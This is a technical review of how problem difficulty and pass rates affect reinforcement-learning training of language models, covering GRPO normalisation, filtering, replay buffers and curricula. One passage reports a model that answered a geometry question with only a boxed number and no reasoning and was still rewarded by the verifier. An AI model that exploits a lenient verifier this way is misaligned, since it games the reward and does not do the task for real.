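Whether a problem is too hard depends on the sampling budget. At a pass rate of 1%, 299 rollouts give a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. The rollouts can be spread over several visits to the problem, because eight visits of eight rollouts are as likely to produce a correct answer as one visit of 64.

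Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated how common zero-variance groups would be on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. About 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would give no signal. The model had failed every attempt on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded every time on 7.2%. Bay and Yearick treat these problems as useless at any group size, which is too pessimistic because a model with a true pass rate of 1% on a problem has a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts.

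### How large the update is

In a large group, the standard deviation of the rewards is close to √(p(1−p)). After GRPO's normalisation, a correct rollout therefore has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one −√(p/(1−p)). Correct rollouts make up a share p of the group, so the mean absolute advantage is

$$p\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} + (1-p)\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This peaks at p = 0.5, but any pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8 gives at least 80% of the maximum.

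Bay and Yearick derive an exact version for groups of any size. If k of G rollouts are correct, the update from the group is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\big)$$

Here s̄₊ is the average direction in which the model's weights would move to make the correct rollouts more likely, and s̄₋ is the same for the wrong ones. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards, which equals half the mean absolute advantage. It is 0.5 for four correct rollouts out of eight and 0.33 for one out of eight. The formula applies to the first update on freshly sampled rollouts and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

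Some implementations subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. The advantages are then 1 − p and −p, with a mean absolute value of 2p(1−p). The table compares the two versions. The column for groups of eight includes the zero-variance groups.

| Pass rate | Normalised, large groups | Normalised, groups of 8 | Not normalised, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
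| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Without normalisation, a problem with a 10% pass rate has 36% of the influence of a problem with a 50% pass rate, compared with 60% under normalisation in large groups. Removing normalisation therefore concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty.

### What the normalisation optimises

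Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that the two versions pursue different objectives. Without normalisation, training raises the average of p across problems. With it, training approximately raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, whose slope is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The slope is 2 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95, so a percentage point gained on a very hard or very easy problem counts more than twice as much as one gained on a medium problem. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a "question-level difficulty bias".

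Medium problems can still produce the largest updates despite this extra weight, because a pass rate near 0 or 1 changes little when the model's weights change. For example, if each problem had a single adjustable parameter, a small step would change its pass rate p in proportion to p(1−p). Multiplying that by the slope gives √(p(1−p)), which is largest at p = 0.5.

Bay and Yearick estimate that, with Big-Math's spread of pass rates, problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% contribute 13.9% of the total update without normalisation and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because these problems often produce zero-variance groups. Normalisation helped the hardest quarter of the simulated problems reach a pass rate of 99%, up from 88% without it. But each simulated problem had its own parameter, so learning on one could not help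 or harm another.

Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer either objective. A model that could learn to solve every problem would maximise both, so the choice matters only when the number of updates or the model's capacity is too limited for it to learn them all.

Small groups also distort the advantages. A mixed group of eight has at least one correct rollout, so its mean cannot be below 12.5%. If only one of the eight answers is correct on a problem with a 5% pass rate, that answer gets an advantage of √7 (about 2.65), when the true pass rate would give √19 (about 4.36). Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove that, before normalisation, mixed groups on average underweight correct answers to hard problems and penalise wrong answers to easy ones too little. They also show that normalising by the standard deviation does not remove the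 distortion.

The effect on the whole run is milder than the paper's title suggests. Without normalisation, the zero advantages in the unanimous groups offset the errors in the mixed ones, and the average update still points towards a higher pass rate. Small groups reduce the weight on hard problems, however, when advantages are normalised. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group needs 11 rollouts to reach 95% of the large-group update at a pass rate of 50%, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5%.

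### Theorems about variance and progress

Low reward variance also slows training with a reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

$$V^{-1/3}$$

where V is the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. If everything else stays the same, cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be a slow teacher if it gives them nearly equal scores.

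For a verifier, the variance V is the average of p(1−p) across problems, where p is a problem's pass rate. If every problem has a 1% pass rate, V is about 25 times smaller than if every problem has a 50% pass rate, and the minimum training time given by the bound is about 2.9 times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few rollouts. Because the bound is only a minimum, high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

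Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much a problem can teach by the KL divergence between the starting policy and the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. They state that this is at least p(1−p)/(2β²), where β is the strength of the penalty, and conclude that pass rates near 0.5 are the most useful. However, the bound is only an approximation for large β. Their exact expression is

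$$D = \log\big(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta}\big) - \frac{p}{\beta}$$

At p = 0.5 and β = 0.1, D is 4.3, well below the supposed minimum of 12.5. When β is small, D peaks at a pass rate close to β, so with β = 0.1 the most useful problems by this measure are the ones the model solves about 10% of the time. A weak penalty allows the policy to change a lot, and a hard problem leaves more room for improvement. D measures the distance to the best policy, not how quickly training covers that distance, so it gives only weak support for choosing any particular pass rate.

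### A strong signal may not transfer

None of these results concerns the problems that the developer ultimately cares about. For a small step of size η on one training problem, the change in test performance J is approximately

$$\Delta J_{\text{test}} \approx \eta\,\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\;\nabla J_{\text{test}} \cdot \big(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-\big)$$

The pass rate determines the square-root factor. The product that follows it depends on whether the difference between right and wrong answers to this problem also matters on the test. If the model guessed the right answer by luck, the product can be negative.

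*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training a model separately on each of 30 problems: ten easy, ten medium and ten that the model had failed in all eight initial attempts. Training on easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved test accuracy. The hard problems had mixed effects, and many left the model worse than before training. In one example, the model learned to earn a high reward on a hard problem, but its policy moved much further from the starting point than it did on easier problems. In another, the model answered a geometry question with only the boxed number 40 and no reasoning, and the verifier rewarded the response because the answer was correct.

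A stronger training signal may only speed up early progress. *Prompt replay* prioritized problems with pass rates near 0.5. This increased the mean absolute advantage and made accuracy rise faster at first, but accuracy then levelled off and the baseline caught up. The researchers attribute the plateau to overly aggressive reuse of prompts.

### Comparing easy, medium and hard problems

Bae and colleagues compared pass-rate bands while keeping the batch size fixed. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model generated 16 rollouts per problem, and the training system replaced any problem whose pass rate fell outside the chosen band. The table shows the average score on five maths benchmarks.

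| Pass rates kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All problems | 26.3 |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| 0.1–0.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.2–0.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.3–0.7 | 30.1 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 29.9 |

Training on any of the last three bands gave almost the same score, as expected from the broad peak in update size. For a 7B model, training on the band from 0.3 to 0.7 raised the average score from 39.6 to 41.8.

Small differences in the 3B results may be chance. Removing only problems the model always failed lowered the score to 24.9, and removing only those it always solved lowered it to 24.2. Neither kind gives a correctness signal, so it is hard to see why removing one would hurt when removing both helped. The comparison also favours narrow bands because it held the number of updates constant but not the number of rollouts. To fill a batch with problems with pass rates between 0.4 and 0.6, the system had to generate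 and discard many rollouts.

Slightly harder problems may be better later in training. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) trained a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model on school-level maths problems from GSM8K. Some runs always used problems that the current policy solved three to five times out of eight, while others started with easier problems and moved through progressively harder bands. Each result is an average of three runs.

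| Training problems | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| All, no selection | 64.4% |
| Always 3–5 correct out of 8 | 64.5% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 65.2% |
| Progression as far as 2–4 correct out of 8 | 65.9% |
| Another 100 updates at 1–3 correct out of 8 | 64.1% |

In all three runs, accuracy rose above the fixed-medium result by the 2–4 stage and fell after the move to the hardest band. The first three rows show each run's best test score, so those scores are slightly inflated, whereas the researchers chose the 2–4 checkpoint without using the test set. The model at that checkpoint had also trained on the easier bands, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the 2–4 band. The fixed order came within a point without using updated pass rates.

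*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also found medium problems the most useful when it compared whole training subsets. Problems the model had failed in all eight attempts were the least useful. Training on easy and medium problems together produced better models than training on the full dataset, so adding the hardest problems made the models worse.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, seemingly reached the opposite conclusion. They measured pass rates before training, then trained each model on the easiest, middle or hardest tenth of the problems, or on a random tenth. Each run used the same number of problems, rollouts and updates. The table gives the gain on GSM8K in percentage points and, in brackets, the share of training groups that were mixed.

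| Subset | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 3.5 (4%) | 8.3 (8%) | 14.9 (7%) | 36.5 (21%) |
| Middle | 26.7 (25%) | 24.3 (19%) | 28.5 (23%) | 39.4 (42%) |
| Random | 29.5 (19%) | 34.9 (18%) | 36.2 (22%) | 39.4 (39%) |
| Hardest | 34.2 (34%) | 39.4 (30%) | 37.3 (40%) | 40.3 (55%) |

Training on the hardest subset gave the best results for all four models, and that subset also had the most mixed groups. The policy soon solved the easier problems every time, but it kept producing both right and wrong answers to the hardest ones. This supports the argument from variance, provided that p is the pass rate during training and not before it. Pikus and colleagues also used "hard" differently, to mean the hardest tenth of a fairly easy dataset, and the models could evidently solve many of these problems some of the time.

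The share of mixed groups does not fully explain the results. The random subset beat the middle one for three models despite having fewer mixed groups, perhaps because it contained some of the hardest problems or because a range of difficulty itself helps. Gains of more than 30 points on school-level maths may also come partly from the models learning the expected answer format.

The evidence that training on hard problems transfers to harder tests is very weak. After training on the hardest subset, Qwen3-4B solved 6 of the 15 problems (40.0%) in one part of AIME 2025 within eight attempts, compared with 5 (33.3%) before.

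### Pass rates change and are hard to measure

Selecting problems from a narrow band of pass rates depends partly on luck, because the rates are estimated from few attempts. Pikus and colleagues used only five attempts per problem on GSM8K, and many methods use eight. With eight, a problem that the model solves 10% of the time has a 43% chance of looking unsolvable because every attempt fails. A filter that keeps problems with three to five correct answers out of eight would reject 29% of problems with a true pass rate of 50% and accept 20% of those with a true pass rate of 20%.

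Pass rates also change during training. Li and colleagues tracked 1,495 GSM8K problems over one epoch, estimating each pass rate from 32 attempts. The average pass rate rose from 66% to 80%. Of the 270 problems that started in the medium band, only 56 were in it at the end, although the ranking from easy to hard stayed similar. Some of this movement is sampling error, since more than 80% of the problems that left their starting band later returned to it.

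Because each problem appeared only once in that pass, most of the improvement must have come from training on other problems. A problem the policy cannot solve now may therefore become useful later. *Prompt replay* warns that excluding such problems can prevent the policy from ever learning them, and that excluding problems it always solves can let it forget them, so its method keeps mixing in prompts from the whole dataset.

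Problems with a pass rate near zero may also require the skills that the model lacks. Davis and Recht stress that training on correct answers makes no progress if neither the model nor the developer can produce any. More rollouts help only when the pass rate is small but not zero, and the number needed rises quickly as the pass rate falls. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a 95% chance of one success takes about 3,000 attempts. Hints can sometimes make such a problem usable with far fewer attempts.

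### How training can lose rare solutions

Training on a mixed group can also make a correct method less likely if no attempt in the group uses it. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time, usually by a standard method but in 2% of attempts by an unusual one. If a group contains only standard solutions and mistakes, training on it strengthens the standard method, and the unusual one can lose probability.

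Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group produces an update but misses the rare solutions. If τ is the probability of a rare correct solution, then

$$P(\text{mixed, but rare solution missed}) = (1-\tau)^G - (p-\tau)^G - (1-p)^G$$

The first term is the chance that no rollout uses the rare method. The other two subtract the chances that every rollout is a common correct solution or that every rollout is wrong. With p = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, the result is 48% for groups of 2, 84% for groups of 8, 52% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 128. The risk is greatest at the intermediate sizes that developers commonly use, because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the rare solution.

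Their experiments fit this pattern. Increasing the group size from 2 to 8 improved single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025 but lowered pass@256. The proposed remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies each advantage by

$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{G}\right)^{\gamma}$$

which reduces the weight of problems that the policy already solves often. With γ = 1 and large groups, the mean absolute advantage peaks at a pass rate of 25% instead of 50%. For a 7B Qwen2.5 model trained with groups of eight, this kind of weighting raised average pass@256 on maths from 64.1% to 70.3% without extra rollouts.

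Missed solutions are probably only part of the cause, because pass@k could still fall during training on a maze task where each problem had exactly one correct path, and so no alternative to lose. Still, the best pass rate for training seems to depend on the goal. A developer who wants the policy to keep many ways of solving a problem has reason to train on harder problems than the variance alone would suggest.

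## Choosing problems before and during training

To train on problems in a chosen range of pass rates, a developer has to find out which problems fall in that range. Measuring a pass rate takes rollouts, which already use more compute than any other part of reinforcement learning, and the result goes out of date as the policy improves. Selection methods therefore differ mainly in when they measure difficulty and how many extra rollouts they use to do it.

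### Filtering before training starts

The simplest method is to have the model attempt every problem several times before training and drop the problems it always or never solves. Rahman and colleagues kept problems that the model solved 1 to 15 times out of 16. Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) used the same range in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* for an 8B agent that can search the web and run code. Their 30B agent was stronger before reinforcement learning, so they kept only problems it solved 1 to 6 times out of 8.

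*Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* describes a filter that needs less compute, which makes five attempts at each problem and keeps problems with a pass rate above 0 and up to 0.8. In *P1-VL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on physics olympiad problems, made 72 attempts at each one, and dropped problems with a pass rate above 0.7. The *Nemotron-Cascade* team removed only easy problems, defined as those an earlier 7B model solved in at least 75% of 16 attempts.

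These bands give quite different results for the same problem, even though they look similar. The table gives the calculated chance that each filter keeps a problem with a true pass rate of 10%, 50% or 90%, and the number of rollouts each filter would need for 50,000 problems.

| Filter | Correct answers required | Kept at 10% | Kept at 50% | Kept at 90% | Rollouts for 50,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
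| Rahman and colleagues; Deng and colleagues, 8B agent | 1–15 of 16 | 81% | Nearly 100% | 81% | 800,000 |
| Deng and colleagues, 30B agent | 1–6 of 8 | 57% | 96% | 19% | 400,000 |
| *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* | 1–4 of 5 | 41% | 94% | 41% | 250,000 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 0–11 of 16 | Nearly 100% | 96% | 2% | 800,000 |
| Luo and colleagues | 1–50 of 72 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 3.6 million |

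With only five attempts, the filter discards most of the problems that the model solves 10% of the time. This matters little if the developer has more problems than the run can use, but is wasteful if difficult problems are scarce.

Even the filters that need less compute need a lot compared with training. Deng and colleagues trained their 8B agent for 400 steps, with 128 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, or about 410,000 rollouts in total. Filtering 50,000 problems with eight attempts each would take almost as many. They also filtered far more problems than they used, ending up with a set of 151,218 when training used 51,200.

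The 30B agent trained on 20,701 problems prepared in advance for the first 160 steps. For the last 40 steps, it trained on further problems filtered with the partly trained model. Waiting to filter the later problems saved rollouts and kept the pass rates more up to date.

Stopping early also saves rollouts. If the rule is 1 to 15 correct out of 16, the model can stop as soon as it has given both a right and a wrong answer. For a problem with pass rate p, the average number of attempts is then

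$$1 + \sum_{n=1}^{15}\big(p^n + (1-p)^n\big)$$

On average, this takes 3.0 rollouts for a problem with p = 0.5, 8.3 for one with p = 0.1 or 0.9, and 16 for one that the model always or never solves. Suppose the model always or never solves a fifth of the 50,000 problems, two fifths have a pass rate of 0.5, and two fifths have a pass rate of 0.1 or 0.9. Filtering all 50,000 then takes about 385,000 rollouts, compared with 800,000 at 16 per problem.

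In web research, one attempt can involve dozens of searches, so Deng and colleagues filtered questions without running any. They had a strong language model answer each question 32 times from memory and kept the questions with a pass rate below 0.3. This shows whether a question requires looking things up, but not whether the agent can answer it after searching.

### Broken problems and test questions

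A problem can have a low pass rate because it is hard or because it is flawed. The sail problem from the one-problem experiments had a slightly wrong answer key, which the untrained model matched in 6% of its attempts. A filter would have classed the problem as hard, and the rule that keeps problems with 1 to 15 correct answers in 16 attempts would have kept it 63% of the time. Selecting harder problems is likely to increase the share with such errors.

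*Nemotron-Cascade* therefore checked the answers separately. It had DeepSeek-R1 attempt each problem up to eight times and kept only the problems where R1's most common answer matched the answer key. This check also removes problems that have a correct answer key but that R1 cannot solve, which may be among the most useful ones for a strong policy.

To check their answers, Luo and colleagues instead had three language models each extract the answer from the published solution, and required at least two to agree. This catches copying errors but not mistakes in the solution itself. When the policy failed a problem in all 72 attempts, another model checked for missing values or a mismatch between the text and the figure, and rewrote ambiguous wording. The team discarded only the problems it could not repair.

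Some of those failures may have been verifier errors. The team measured pass rates with only a rule-based checker, whereas training also used a language model to recognise correct answers in an unexpected form.

Guessing can also make pass rates misleading. A model that guesses at random on four-option multiple-choice questions has a pass rate of 25%, which falls within every band in the table. *Nemotron-Cascade* removed multiple-choice and true-or-false questions for this reason. It also removed proofs, questions with several parts and questions that refer to a figure.

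To keep test questions out of training, the team checked the training problems for runs of nine consecutive words or tokens that also appear in common maths benchmarks. This finds close copies but misses reworded problems. It can also remove unrelated problems that share a stock phrase, such as the nine-word "Find the number of ordered pairs of positive integers".

Merging public collections can introduce duplicates, because the collections often draw on the same sources. A problem that appears three times gets three times the weight in training, and a training problem that also appears in the held-out set makes progress look better than it is. Deng and colleagues removed duplicates after merging their newer datasets.

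### Choosing problems by their learning curves

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, chose problems by how their rewards changed over a training run. They first trained a model on a full set of 8,523 maths problems and recorded the average reward for each problem in each pass. With r_i,k for the reward of problem i in pass k and r̄_k for the average over all problems, the score is

$$s_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (r_{i,k} - \bar{r}_k)^2}{\sum_k (1 - \bar{r}_k)^2}$$

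A problem scores 1 if its rewards follow the average curve exactly, and 0 if the model always solves it. Suppose the average reward over three passes is 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. A problem with rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 scores 0.97, while one that the model never solves scores −0.66. The method therefore favours problems that the model learns at about the average pace.

Training on the selected 1,389 problems, about 16% of the original set, gave slightly better results than training on all 8,523. But selecting them requires first training on the full set, so it saves computation only if the developer reuses the subset, for example in repeated experiments. The model was also from the Qwen2.5-Math family, which improves substantially after training on very few problems.

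Later results show that the choice of problems can matter little for such models. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on either all 1,389 LIMR problems or random samples of 28 of them. The average score over six maths benchmarks was 40.1% with all the problems and 39.2% with the random samples.

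Their own method, LIFT, needs neither answer keys nor a training run. The model writes the beginning of a solution, and the method compares the probability of that text with and without the question in the prompt:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=1}^{K} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid \text{question},\, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid \text{no question},\, y_{<t})}$$

Here y_t is the t-th token and K is the length of the beginning. A high score means the solution depends strongly on the question. An earlier method needed complete solutions, but 26–32% of those ran to the length limit, mostly because the model had started repeating itself. LIFT used 3.7 to 9.1 times fewer tokens.

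The subsets it chose were only slightly better than random ones. In six comparisons, the difference in average score ranged from −0.7 to +1.3 points. The selection score measures how far the solution depends on the question, not whether the model sometimes gets the answer right.

### Discarding problems during training

A developer can also select problems during training, using the current policy's rollouts. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced dynamic sampling, in which the policy generates a group of rollouts for each problem. The training system discards the zero-variance groups and draws new problems until the batch is full of mixed groups.

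If a share m of groups is mixed, filling a batch with only mixed groups takes 1/m times as many rollouts as usual. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal on the Big-Math collection, so each update would need about 1.8 times as many rollouts. If only a fifth of groups are still mixed later in training, each update needs five times as many.

Dynamic sampling and ordinary GRPO produce about the same number of mixed groups from the same number of rollouts. Suppose a developer has enough compute to generate 100,000 groups, and half of them are mixed. With 128 groups per batch, ordinary GRPO makes about 780 updates with about 64 mixed groups each, while dynamic sampling makes about 390 updates with 128 mixed groups each. Both learn from about 50,000 mixed groups, so any advantage from dynamic sampling must come from larger, steadier updates.

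Results with dynamic sampling vary. When the DAPO team added it as the last of several changes to GRPO, a 32B model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 42 to 50. Deng and colleagues saw no improvement when training their agents with it, but they had already filtered their problems, which probably left less for it to remove. The *Nemotron-Cascade* team found that dynamic sampling made training on instruction following much more stable.

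Online filtering to a middle band also discards mixed groups whose pass rates fall outside the band. Bae and colleagues used it in the comparison of pass-rate bands described earlier. It takes more compute because a pass rate estimated from eight rollouts often falls outside the band by chance.

### Using results the run already has

Training produces rollouts on every problem it uses, so a developer can use the results to choose later problems without generating more rollouts. After each pass over its maths problems, *Nemotron-Cascade* removed those that the policy had solved every time or never. It gave each unsolved problem a 10% chance of returning for the next pass, in case the policy had since learned to solve it, and each fully solved problem a 1% chance, in case the policy could no longer solve it.

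If 5,000 of 10,000 problems gave mixed results, 2,000 were unsolved and 3,000 were fully solved, the next pass would contain all 5,000 mixed problems, about 200 of the unsolved ones and about 30 of the solved ones. According to the team, about 90% of the training samples then gave a useful signal, and accuracy became much more stable, especially late in training.

The disadvantage is that the information can be a full pass out of date. The starting set had at least 14,000 problems and each step used 128, so the first pass took at least 109 steps. *Nemotron-Cascade* used the method with 8B and 14B models.

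*Prompt replay* describes a method that reacts faster. It stores useful problems in a buffer and returns to them within a few steps. In the main experiments, each step worked as follows:

1. Fill up to 24 of the 32 places in the batch from the buffer. Among the problems that are due to return, choose those whose last pass rate was closest to 0.5.
2. Fill the remaining places with problems from the full dataset.
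3. Generate 16 new rollouts for every problem in the batch and update the policy.
4. Calculate each problem's pass rate from these rollouts. If it lies between 0.25 and 0.75, put the problem in the buffer and block it for the next 10 steps.
5. Remove a problem from the buffer after 15 reuses. It can still come up again through the full dataset.

The method stores only problems and generates new rollouts each time, so the policy always learns from its current behaviour. Selection requires no extra rollouts because it uses pass rates from the rollouts already generated for training.

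However, the policy trains on new problems more slowly. When the buffer fills 24 places, only 8 remain for other problems, so one pass over the 13,000 problems in the smaller dataset takes about 1,600 steps instead of 400.

### Predicting pass rates

Replay can choose only among problems the policy has recently attempted, but other methods predict a problem's pass rate before the policy attempts it. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, describe the common procedure. After each update, a small prediction model learns from the latest problems and their results. It then predicts pass rates for a large pool of candidates, and the policy trains on those whose predicted rates are closest to a target, usually 0.5.

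Such a predictor is always slightly behind, because it learns from the policy before an update and chooses problems for the policy after it. Wen and colleagues derive a bound of the form

$$\text{average error} \le \text{error from limited data} + L\eta G$$

where η is the learning rate, G is the largest possible gradient, and L measures how strongly a change in the weights affects the failure rate on a problem. More data reduces the first term but not the second. If an estimate is k updates old, the second term can be up to k times as large.

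To fix this, they train the predictor to forecast the next step's results from the current step's, so that it learns how difficulty is changing. They report that this makes predictions more reliable and language model training faster. But a single update usually changes a language model very little, so older estimates are probably the larger problem.

*DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared several predictions of problem difficulty with fresh rollouts from the current policy in a run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. One method used the results of the policy's last attempt at the problem, another compared the problem with similar ones, and a third asked the model itself to judge the difficulty. The existing methods were off by more than 0.25 on average, and their errors began to grow after about 40 training steps. Part of this error is unavoidable sampling error, because even two fresh sets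 of rollouts differed by about 0.17.

Their own method corrects old results for changes in the policy. If r_k is 1 for a correct stored rollout and 0 for an incorrect one, the estimated pass rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\text{probability of rollout } k \text{ now}}{\text{probability of rollout } k \text{ when sampled}}$$

Suppose the buffer holds two correct and two incorrect rollouts. If the current policy is twice as likely to write each correct one and half as likely to write each incorrect one, the weights are 2, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. The estimate is then 80% instead of 50%.

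The correction becomes unreliable for long responses, because small changes in each token's probability multiply. If every token in a 3,000-token response becomes 0.1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 20 times as likely. Zhou and colleagues therefore limit the weights, which keeps single rollouts from dominating but introduces some error.

### What selection gains

How much selection appears to help depends on what a comparison holds constant. When methods are compared at the same number of training steps, one can look better because it used more rollouts per step. Comparing them at the same number of rollouts removes that advantage. Comparing them at the same wall-clock time also accounts for the time spent on selection, but the result depends on the hardware.

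Jiang and colleagues trained every model for 270 steps and averaged the results over four runs. They also tested GRESO, a 2025 method that uses past rewards to predict which groups will have zero variance and skips them. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Model and problem set | Random 4% | 4% chosen by LIFT | All problems | All problems with GRESO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
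| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 350 MATH problems | 38.0 | 38.4 | 39.4 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 1,389 LIMR problems | 39.3 | 40.6 | 40.1 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 1,389 LIMR problems | 56.8 | 57.3 | 56.6 | 57.2 |

GRESO improved the average by 0.6 to 1.1 points compared with training on all problems. The differences are small relative to the variation between runs, particularly for the DeepSeek model, but all are positive. Bae and colleagues' online filter gave a larger gain but used more rollouts.

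Pikus and colleagues compared easy and hard subsets using the same number of training rollouts for each, but they didn't count the rollouts used to find those subsets. For GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, finding them took about 37,000 rollouts.

The wall-clock comparisons mostly show faster early learning. In tests with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, *Prompt replay* led its baseline early on, partly because it used fewer rollouts on problems the policy never solved, which left time for more steps. The lead did not last, and in two of the three experiments the baseline ran for longer and levelled off about two points higher. Each experiment had only one run, so that gap could be chance.

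The time saved depended on whether generating rollouts was the bottleneck. In one Qwen3-8B experiment, responses were so long that the team had to double the number of GPUs generating rollouts. Those GPUs were then partly idle during weight updates, so needing fewer rollouts no longer shortened the run. Qwen3-8B also failed every attempt on fewer problems than the smaller Llama model did, so there were fewer wasted rollouts to avoid.

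Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern on MATH-500. Most selection methods raised accuracy faster than random selection, both per step and in wall-clock time, but final accuracy was only 0.5 to 2.4 points higher. Random selection reached 67.4% and the best methods 69.8%, a difference of 12 problems out of 500. On the benchmark's hardest questions, the selection methods scored between 43.3% and 49.0%, compared with 45.5% for random selection.

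More accurate difficulty estimates mainly reduced the number of steps needed to reach a given score. They did not clearly improve the final score. Asking the model to judge difficulty gave relatively poor estimates, yet the final score was 69.8%, the same as with Zhou and colleagues' correction.

Selection can also raise the final score. In Khatri and colleagues' much larger runs, dropping mastered problems raised the fitted ceiling. Short experiments may therefore miss a benefit that appears only after a policy has mastered much of its training set. For most of the smaller studies, though, it is safer to conclude only that selection saves training time.

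### Ordering problems from easy to hard

A developer can also keep all the problems and control when the policy trains on them. In the GSM8K experiment described earlier, Li and colleagues compared a fixed order from easy to hard with a staged order, for which they measured difficulty again during training.

For the staged version, they set aside 128 problems from each of five difficulty bands. Every 50 updates, the policy attempted the set-aside problems from its current band. If accuracy did not improve by more than about one percentage point over the next 100 updates, training moved to the next band, starting from the best checkpoint so far.

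The pass rates used to set the fixed order became inaccurate as the policy improved. At step 5,500, the next 500 problems had an average pass rate of 40% when measured before training, but the policy solved them 56% of the time. The schedule still worked because the problems mostly kept their order of difficulty. In a separate, ordinary run, the rank correlation between their difficulty at the start and at the end was 0.81.

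Remeasuring difficulty added little benefit. In the three runs, the best staged policy scored 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4 points higher than the fixed order. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so the two smaller gains amount to about three and five problems. The staged policy beat training with no selection more clearly, by 1.0 to 2.2 points.

Training on the hardest band lowered test accuracy more consistently, by 1.3 to 2.2 points. In the run with detailed measurements, accuracy on the set-aside problems from that band also fell, from 52% to 45%, so the policy was getting worse even at the kind of problem it was training on.

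The limit may differ in other settings. The experiment used one 1.5B model and a single problem per update, whereas the larger runs used 128. With so few rollouts, a lucky guess or an unusual mistake strongly affects the update.

Luo and colleagues began with problems with a pass rate below 70% and lowered this limit in stages. As the problems became harder, they raised the number of rollouts per problem and the maximum response length. At a pass rate of 5%, going from 8 to 16 rollouts raises the chance that a group contains both correct and incorrect answers from 34% to 56%. A developer who moves to harder problems without increasing the group size therefore gets a weaker signal from each batch.

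### How selection goes wrong

Filtering by pass rate also changes the mix of topics, because a model is better at some subjects than others. Shen and colleagues normalised reward scores within each domain to avoid this in RLHF. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* found that combinatorics made up half of its maths data, so it sampled equally from number theory, combinatorics, algebra and geometry. It also matched the amount of code to the amount of maths.

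Deng and colleagues also adjusted the mix. After filtering the data for their 8B agent, they had about 125,000 web questions and 110,000 others. They kept only a third of the web questions so that web research would not dominate.

Filtering can also make the policy worse at problems it no longer trains on. The methods above guard against this by still drawing some problems from the full set. Zhou and colleagues instead sample from the whole range of difficulty but choose medium problems more often.

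In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a fully solved problem has a 1% chance of returning on each pass, so it waits 100 passes on average. The method therefore relies on the few solved problems that do return to preserve what the policy learned from the others. An unsolved problem has a 10% chance of returning, so the chance that it stays out for four passes in a row is 0.9⁴, or 66%. As a result, many problems would still be excluded when the policy became able to solve them later in the run.

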